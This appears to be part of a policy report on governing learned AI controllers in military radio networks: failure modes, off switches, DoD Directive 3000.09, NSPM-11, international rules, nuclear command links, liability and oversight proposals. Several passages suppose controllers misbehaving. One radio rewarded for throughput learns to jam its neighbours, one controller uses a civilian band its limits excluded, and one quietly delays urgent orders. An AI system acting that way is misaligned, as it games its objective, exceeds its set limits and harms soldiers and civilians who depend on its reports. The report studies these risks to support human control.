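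A controller's rules fail when two of them conflict or when a situation arises that they weren't written for. "Never exceed one watt" and "always deliver fire orders" are both sensible, but they conflict when jamming makes one watt too weak to get an order through. Unless the commander has said which rule takes priority, the controller follows a default set by an engineer. If the rules prove wrong during a battle, the person with authority to change them may be out of reach.

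Fallback plans such as PACE, which lists four means of communication, rely on the means not all failing together. If each fails 10% of the time for unrelated reasons, all four fail together only 0.01% of the time. If a common cause, such as one satellite company or one flawed software update, disables all four 2% of the time, total failure is about 200 times as frequent.

A learned controller can itself become a common cause of failure. Programmes like MINC aim to combine every available network under one layer of software, which makes good use of each link in normal conditions. But if that software stops working or malfunctions, the primary, alternate, contingency and emergency means of communication may all fail with it. At least one of them should stay outside the controller's control, even though this wastes some capacity.

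People also need to practise using a fallback before they have to rely on it. In *Military must train to fight when communications break down*, Losey (2023) reports a panel at which Andrew Metrick, of the Center for a New American Security, said that forces should assume communications will "break and fail" in places. Matt Farmer, an Army doctrine analyst, said that the Army has to be able to operate without perfect communications, and that jamming has pushed it towards decentralising some operations. Training with the controller off helps prepare units for these conditions by maintaining manual skills and teaching company commanders what they may decide for themselves when no order arrives.

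The weakness of such training is that everybody knows when it starts. A real failure is hard to notice because the controller stays on and goes wrong gradually. Exercises should therefore sometimes include an unannounced fault, such as urgent orders slipping to the back of the queue while the packet figures stay high, and measure how long the staff take to find it. But units have limited training time, and training without the controller leaves less of it for learning to use the controller well.

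### Switching the controller off

In a radio network, an off switch intended as a last resort can cut the communications it was supposed to save. Suppose headquarters reaches company C through relays A and B, and the controller has moved all of them to a new channel. Headquarters orders everyone back to the planned channel. If A obeys immediately, it can no longer pass the order to B, which is still on the new channel, so the order never reaches B or C.

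A better order names a time, such as "return to the plan at 14:30", and leaves a few minutes for the order to spread. Some radios will still miss it. If each of 50 radios has a 95% chance of receiving the order, the chance that all of them do is about 8%, and on average two or three miss it. Those radios need a fallback rule, such as returning to the planned channel after ten minutes of silence. Ten minutes is a long time to be out of contact under fire, but a much shorter limit would make radios abandon a good channel whenever a hill blocks the signal.

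Radios that share a channel but follow different routing rules can trap packets in a loop. For example, a node under the learned controller may send a packet to a neighbour that has already switched to the backup protocol. If the backup protocol's best route leads back through the first node, the neighbour returns the packet, and the two nodes pass it back and forth until it reaches its hop limit. With a limit of 64 hops and 8 milliseconds per hop, one lost packet occupies the channel for about half a second.

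The enemy may have been jamming the planned channels, which could be why the controller left them. An operator who sees strange behaviour may therefore do better to freeze the controller, keeping the radios on their present routes and channels, before switching back to the planned ones. Freezing breaks no working links and gives the staff time to test the planned channels. The frozen settings work only until the jammer or the units move, which in a fast battle may be a minute or two.

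## Rules, authority and responsibility

Someone must have the authority to approve a learned controller before a unit switches it on, and someone must answer afterwards for what it did. In the United States, the strictest published rules for software that acts alone apply to weapons, so whether they cover a network controller depends on whether it counts as a weapon.

### Whether a network controller is a weapon

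The main text is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), known as Directive 3000.09. It defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can "select and engage targets" by itself, even if an operator can override it. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected. Both kinds must allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" and pass realistic tests against an enemy who adapts. Outside a few listed uses, autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding.

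The directive does not apply to autonomous cyberspace capabilities, unarmed platforms, or anything else that isn't a weapon system. It refers to the department's dictionary of military terms for the meaning of "weapon system", which has long included weapons and the related equipment, people and services they need to be self-sufficient. A broad reading could include a radio network, because artillery can't fight without receiving orders. Most officials would probably read the term more narrowly, as the equipment that belongs to a particular weapon. The table applies the narrow reading to four cases.

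| Software | Does the directive apply? | Does it need senior review? |
|---|---|---|
| Routing controller | Only as part of a weapon system | No |
| Radio that learns to jam | Probably, if it counts as a weapon | Probably not, if it attacks only equipment |
| Cyber-defence agent | No | No |
| Controller that decides which targeting data arrives first | Only as part of a weapon system | Not while an operator selects the targets |

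The routing controller is the easiest case, but the directive still deals with its effects. The directive lists communications degradation and jamming as causes of failure, so whoever tests an armed drone has to check what it does when its link breaks, but nobody has to test the software that might break the link. If a routing controller loses a cease-fire order, the drone may attack people the commander no longer wants to attack. That attack fits the directive's definition of an unintended engagement, even though the directive doesn't cover routing software, which is one of the likely causes.

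Jamming is harder to classify. The directive covers "non-kinetic" force, and a jammer that picks out enemy radios and transmits over them without human approval arguably selects and engages targets. It would need testing and human judgement, but probably not senior review, because the directive exempts weapons that apply non-lethal, non-kinetic force to equipment. The exemption takes no account of who depends on that equipment, so it could still apply if the jammer blocked an ambulance dispatcher's radio and a patient died as a result.

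A radio could also learn to jam without anyone intending it. If designers reward a radio for its own throughput, it may learn that transmitting over a neighbouring network drives that network to another channel. Its designers didn't mean to build a jammer, so they would not submit it for review. The directive requires a new review when the algorithms of an approved autonomous weapon change substantially, but that rule would not apply to a radio that was never approved as a weapon.

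The directive has excluded cyberspace capabilities since its first version, in 2012. Michael Horowitz, who co-wrote the aircraft-identification study and was then a Pentagon official, told DefenseScoop (2023) that other rules govern cyber systems and that the department saw no need to cover them in the directive. That justifies the exclusion only if the other rules require comparable testing and human judgement. A newer instruction, in force since 8 September 2026, may help. It requires a person to approve AI-generated changes to functions critical for safety or security, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. The instruction deals with how developers write software. It might also cover a language-model agent that reconfigures a router by writing a script, but it would not cover a policy trained by reinforcement learning, which writes no code.

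The last case shows most clearly that the label "weapon" has little to do with the consequences. Suppose three drones each send a 150-kilobyte picture of a different enemy vehicle over a shared 16-kilobit-per-second link. Each picture takes 75 seconds to send, so the three arrive after 75, 150 and 225 seconds. If all the vehicles will be under cover within two minutes, the artillery can fire only at the one whose picture arrived first. An officer still selects the target, but has only one option, which the controller determined by sending that picture first. The directive treats cueing targets to operators and prioritising them as functions of a semi-autonomous weapon. Software that did this inside an artillery system would therefore have to meet the directive's testing rules, while the same software in the battalion's network would not.

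### The proposal to count the whole chain as a weapon

CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* would remove that difference. It starts from the directive's definition, which depends on what a system does, not what it is made of. Modern software can combine sensor reports, assign targets and determine what to strike and when. CSIS argues that this already amounts to selecting and engaging targets, and that such software will soon do it without a person in the loop. Drones carry out roughly 80% of strike missions in Ukraine, and CSIS regards the software that coordinates them as the real warfighting system. It would therefore define an autonomous weapon system as any agent that can select and engage targets without further human intervention, whether that agent is inside a munition or is the software that commands one.

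Under that definition a routing controller still isn't a weapon, because it selects no targets, and the controller that orders the targeting data is a borderline case. But CSIS also describes the result much more broadly, as covering any agent in the military whose actions can lead to a kill or to destruction. That would include routing controllers and even software that schedules fuel deliveries, because tanks need fuel to fight, and three senior officials couldn't review all of those systems carefully.

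Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* argues for clarifying the current terms instead. For example, if a commander approves a drone attack on a particular formation of tanks, and the tanks scatter before the drones arrive 20 minutes later, the directive leaves it unclear whether the drones may hunt for them one by one, and who would be responsible if doing so broke the law of war. The article also notes that a weapon's autonomy depends partly on how a force chooses to use it, since some drones that could attack alone reportedly wait for an operator's decision. That is a fair objection to defining weapons by what their software could do. However, the article concedes that autonomy may come to lie more in a network of connected systems than in any single weapon, which is close to CSIS's point. The Washington Examiner's opinion article *Trump’s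 AI mandate* favors building human control into the systems over redefining them.

Falling under the directive may also bring less scrutiny than its text suggests. Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the senior review because officials can waive it in cases of urgent military need. It also cited a Pentagon spokesperson who reportedly said in 2019, seven years after the directive's first version, that no weapon had yet been required to go through the review.

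A better solution would be to keep the definition of "weapon" unchanged and apply the directive's testing rules to any software whose wrong decision could cause someone to fire at the wrong target or keep firing after an order to stop, wherever that software runs. This would cover the controller that loses a cease-fire order and the one that reorders targeting data, without sending either to three senior officials. People would still disagree about how direct the cause has to be, but engineers can settle that more easily than they can define a weapon.

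### The update that NSPM-11 ordered

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which gave the Secretary of War 90 days, until 3 September, to update Directive 3000.09 and ordered a review every year after that. No new text had appeared in press coverage of the Pentagon's plans for autonomy by early December, so the 2023 version is still the latest available to outsiders. The department may have issued an update without publishing it. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, which carries a Bloomberg report, says the military revised its targeting doctrine in April without publishing the revision.

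That doctrine looks ahead to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", which would put people on the loop. However, in *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a defence official told NOTUS that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions, and cited Directive 3000.09. The directive's 2023 text requires appropriate human judgement, not a human in the loop, and sets out how officials may approve weapons that select their own targets.

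A less noticed part of NSPM-11 probably matters more for networks. It ordered separate rules, also within 90 days, for the use of AI in "national security systems". Under American law, these include telecommunications systems used for the command and control of military forces. A learned controller in an army's radios easily fits that description, whether or not it is a weapon. The memorandum calls for the rules to include reporting requirements and, where appropriate, to resemble those for civilian agencies. Within 120 days, by 3 October, officials also had to submit standard methods for testing military and intelligence AI.

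The memorandum requires all AI that the national security agencies adopt to be "controllable", meaning that it must be possible to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and to take corrective action. A strict reading would rule out a controller that nobody can reach while the enemy is jamming, but a sensible one would allow it if it had a local switch or limits that hold without a link. The memorandum also forbids any arrangement that would let a company disable or materially modify a military AI system without the government's knowledge and approval. This protects a unit from losing its network because of a supplier's decision, but it also slows the supplier down when it needs to fix a dangerous flaw in every radio quickly.

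### Faster approval and fewer checkers

The Pentagon's other plans for 2026 mostly aim at speed. The January AI strategy set up a board that can waive requirements not set by law, and it listed testing and certification among the obstacles to remove. A later memorandum on defences against drones is one example of this push for speed. The department reissued it in November as a "corrected copy", according to Vincent (2026) in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*.

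The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty* reprints the department's summary. Officials must treat delay as an operational risk and reuse earlier test data for comparable decisions. Legal reviews should generally take no more than ten days. The department will also support Project Spectrum Strike, AI-driven software to coordinate and authorise the government's use of radio frequencies.

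The argument for speed is strong when a unit has no defence against the drones attacking it, and reusing test data makes sense for a device that stays the same. The memorandum requires a new weapons safety review only when a material change creates a new risk. Whether a change does so is easy to judge for a physical jammer but not for a retrained policy, because two versions with the same hardware, inputs and purpose can still behave differently in a critical situation.

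In September, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that a memo of 30 November set 1 October 2027 for the command's first operational capability. Until then, a small team called Project Agincourt is preparing the command. The National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* expects the office behind the project to influence testing priorities across the department. MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare* quotes the team's leaders as writing that the department would expand or cut systems based on their performance in competitions, exercises and combat.

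Judging systems by their performance with real units would correct many errors of simulation. It would also reward whatever is easy to see in an exercise, and a network controller that fails only under a rare attack can win every peacetime competition. The Senate committee's defence bill would give a similar command its own authority for operational testing. The command would have reason to find faults because its own soldiers' lives would be at stake, but it would also be testing systems that it exists to field. It may never get that authority, since Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous* describes doubtful support in Congress.

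The Pentagon has few staff to promote responsible use of AI. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, reported in October that the Pentagon's Responsible AI Division had filled three of its ten posts by February 2026. Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026) adds that 29 of the 64 tasks in the department's responsible-AI plan were incomplete in April, and that a council meant to coordinate the work did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. The auditors also surveyed officials from ten AI projects, and three didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system once it was in use, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Ten projects out of more than 300 are a small sample, and some were at an early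 stage. But monitoring after fielding is the main way to discover that a controller has encountered conditions its tests left out.

### Rules outside the United States

Some international texts are broad enough to cover communications software, but they are not binding. Those with more legal force are narrower and mostly don't cover it.

NATO's principles of responsible use, which defence ministers adopted in 2021, apply to AI in defence generally, so they cover a routing controller. Governability, the most useful of the six, means being able to detect unintended consequences and switch a system off when it misbehaves. The principles set no threshold for compliance, and each member decides how to apply them.

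The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in 2023, and more than 50 states have since endorsed it. It also covers communications software, because the US description of military AI includes decision aids and even payroll as well as weapons. Under the declaration, states should define the uses of each system clearly, test it throughout its life and ensure senior oversight of applications with serious consequences. The declaration isn't legally binding, and each state decides whether the consequences of using a radio controller are serious enough to require senior oversight.

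The REAIM summits on military AI are similarly broad in scope, and their support from the largest powers is shrinking. About 60 states backed a "Blueprint for Action" at Seoul in 2024, including the United States but not China. At A Coruña in February 2026, 35 of the 85 states present endorsed the final text, but neither the United States nor China did.

The United Nations talks on autonomous weapons are narrower. States that belong to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons took up the subject in 2013, and a group of government experts has worked on a draft text. Just Security attributes the slow progress largely to disagreement over how to define the weapons. The draft describes them, roughly, as combinations of weapons and other technology that can identify, select and engage a target without human intervention. A network could be part of such a combination, but a treaty built on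 this definition would not cover a network alone or a controller that only moves messages. The convention's review conference was due to consider the group's work in November 2026.

Legal review covers more than the weapons talks do, and many states are already required to carry it out. Article 36 of the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires a state that acquires a new "weapon, means or method of warfare" to determine whether its use would be illegal in some or all circumstances. The United States hasn't joined the protocol, but Directive 3000.09 requires legal reviews of the weapons it covers. A learned jammer would probably need a review under Article 36. Most lawyers would probably say that a routing controller would not, because routing harms nobody directly. The controller that sets the order of targeting data is again the hard case, since "means or method" can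 include more than the munition itself. A review examines a system at one moment, so it suits a frozen policy much better than one that keeps learning.

In a 2021 paper, China called for human control and restraint in military uses of AI as a whole, in terms broad enough to cover networks. A much narrower working paper in 2022 described "unacceptable" autonomous weapons by five features: they are lethal, act without any human intervention, can't be stopped once started, kill indiscriminately, and evolve by learning beyond what people expect. A network controller that keeps learning may have the last feature, but it isn't lethal by itself, so the description doesn't cover it. Neither paper shows what the Chinese armed forces require of their own radios.

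### Nuclear orders

In November 2024 President Biden and President Xi agreed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. According to NOTUS, the Senate's version of this year's defence bill would forbid the military from using AI to make that decision. Neither the agreement nor the bill determines who or what controls the networks.

Making and carrying out a decision to use nuclear weapons both depend on messages. Sensors report a possible attack, officers pass on an assessment, a leader decides, and crews receive the order and check that it is genuine. Software that prioritizes these messages can change the decision, even though the leader makes it. If the leader has ten minutes to decide and a network controller delays a sensor report by two, the leader has lost a fifth of that time, and the report might have been the one showing a false alarm. Authentication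 codes, which protect crews against forged orders, can't prevent an order to stand down from arriving too late.

In 2022 the United States, Britain and France made a wider pledge, promising human control and involvement in all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. This wording plausibly covers the network, since carrying a warning or an order is surely critical to informing or executing such a decision. It can't mean that a person approves every packet, though, because ordinary automatic routing would then break the promise. A practical reading would keep controllers that learn, or that nobody can inspect, off the links that carry nuclear warnings and orders, but would allow simple automation that engineers have checked thoroughly. The governments haven't published an interpretation that detailed. The first version of the Political Declaration, in February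 2023, contained a similar promise, but the November version left it out.

### Who answers for a lost order

Suppose that in a real battle, as in the river-crossing game, drone video fills the satellite queue and delays an order, and soldiers die.

The Pentagon told NOTUS in a statement that the operator and the chain of command, not the software, are responsible for the lawful use of an AI tool. This usefully identifies people as responsible, but the international law of command responsibility mainly concerns commanders who fail to prevent or punish crimes by their subordinates. Because a delayed message is not a crime and software is not a subordinate, the case would normally go to an internal inquiry into negligence.

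Such an inquiry would probably find that everyone behaved reasonably. The commander relied on a test report. The signals officer watched a screen that showed nearly all packets getting through. The testers ran the scenarios they were given, and the vendor delivered a controller that met its specification. Each of them can say that another was responsible. It would be easiest, but least useful, to blame the signals officer because she was the last person who could have acted.

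The vendor is the hardest to hold to account in court. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), about a helicopter pilot who drowned after a crash, the US Supreme Court protected military suppliers from many claims over faulty designs, provided that the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment conformed to them, and the supplier warned of dangers that it knew about and the government didn't. A learned controller may not clearly meet these conditions. The government may have specified how many orders should arrive on time, but nobody specified the rule that the controller learned, and the vendor can't warn of behaviour it hasn't discovered. A court might decide that the specification was too vague to protect the vendor, or that the government knowingly bought a system of this kind and accepted its risks.

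Vendors can also argue that they have limited control over their products. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that the Pentagon decided in January to require suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their AI models. A company that can't restrict how a unit uses its product, and under NSPM-11 can't modify it without approval, will reasonably refuse to take responsibility for uses it advised against.

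The fairest principle is that each party answers for what it could control:

- The commander answers for switching the controller on in those conditions, and for the limits it ran under.
- The operator answers for warnings that her screen really showed her.
- The tester answers for the accuracy of the test report, including what it left out.
- The vendor answers for faults that it knew of or could have found with reasonable effort.
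- The official who approved the system answers for accepting the evidence as sufficient.

Under this principle, responsibility for the late order falls mainly on whoever approved a display that couldn't show that an order was late. There will still be failures that none of these people could have prevented. In those cases, the army as an institution should compensate the victims and correct the system, because punishing an individual would add nothing.

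The same questions arise if a controller escapes a jammer by moving to a band that a local hospital uses for its pagers, and disrupts them. Under the constitution of the International Telecommunication Union, states keep full freedom over their military radios but must take measures against harmful interference "so far as possible". In war, commanders must also take feasible precautions to spare civilians, though lawyers disagree about whether the loss of a communications service counts as harm in itself. Written limits from the commander are needed to establish who is responsible. If they allowed the band, the commander should answer for the result. If they excluded it and the controller used it anyway, the vendor or the testers are at fault.

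### Proposals

That is the main argument for an advance control directive, a short order that a commander signs before the mission, setting the controller's limits and naming the officer who may change them. Signing it makes one person decide before the battle which risks are acceptable, and investigators can later compare the log with those limits.

The main objection is that commanders will sign forms they don't understand. A battalion commander planning an attack won't study interference between channels, and units will soon fill in a standard form with the same answers each time. The signature would then protect the vendor and the testers more than the soldiers. Commanders can more easily judge limits written as consequences ("no civilian emergency band, even if we lose video") than technical settings, and a signals officer can translate those limits into settings. The Cove, an Australian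 Army professional-development site, has published draft unit-level procedures for AI targeting because formal doctrine doesn't yet provide any. Signals units could also write their own procedures without waiting for a new directive.

A second proposal would make test evidence compulsory. Section 3 of Directive 3000.09 is a ready model, since it requires realistic tests against an adaptive enemy, further tests after changes, and proof that engineers can quickly reprogram a weapon's algorithms. Similar rules for network controllers would stop a supplier from fielding a system on the strength of average throughput. Critics can reply that a unit under attack needs a better radio now, and that retesting every version would discourage suppliers from fixing small faults. Because simulation has limits, passing the tests would also prove less than people might assume from the certificate. The evidence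 required should therefore depend on how much harm a controller could do. A controller whose choices are as narrow as those of DeepCQ+ needs much less evidence than one that can cut off a company of soldiers.

Logging needs fewer resources than the other proposals. Sending every decision to headquarters would use up a slow link, but each radio can store its own. At 200 bits per decision and one decision a second, a day's log takes about 2 megabytes. At 125 decisions a second it would take 270 megabytes, which still fits on a small memory card. The software instruction of September 2026 requires an evidence package that includes a record of the models, versions and main data sets used, which would let engineers match a log to the exact controller that produced it. An enemy who captured a radio could learn from its log where a unit transmitted and whom it talked to, so radios would have to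 encrypt their logs and delete them after a set time. Some logs may therefore be deleted before an inquiry can examine them.

Incident reports would let one unit learn from another. If a flaw appears once in 1,000 days of use, a single unit will meet it about once in three years and may dismiss it as bad luck, but 100 units together will meet it about every ten days. The Senate's defence bill would require the Pentagon to report incidents involving autonomous weapons to Congress. That duty would presumably not cover a network controller that isn't a weapon, so a reporting requirement for controllers would fit better in the rules for national security systems. Secrecy is a serious objection, because an enemy who obtained a list of failures would know what to try. A classified database open to the units and vendors that need it would reduce that danger. Getting honest reports is harder, because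 soldiers who expect punishment won't report their own mistakes. Civil aviation has dealt with this by shielding many people who report promptly, and an army that wants good reports will also have to give up some of its power to punish.

Finally, authority could vary with the threat, as in the Army's "risk continuum", because a fixed rule would be too loose in peacetime or too strict under fire. But an enemy could trigger the change on purpose, and units used to looser rules will be slow to return to the strict ones. Both problems are smaller if a named commander, not the software, changes the level, and if every looser level expires unless someone renews it. A commander who is cut off can't change or renew the level, so the advance control directive should also specify the level at which the controller runs when it has no contact with anyone. That level can be high for reversible actions,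 such as changing channel, but should be close to zero for cutting off a unit or jamming a band that civilians share.
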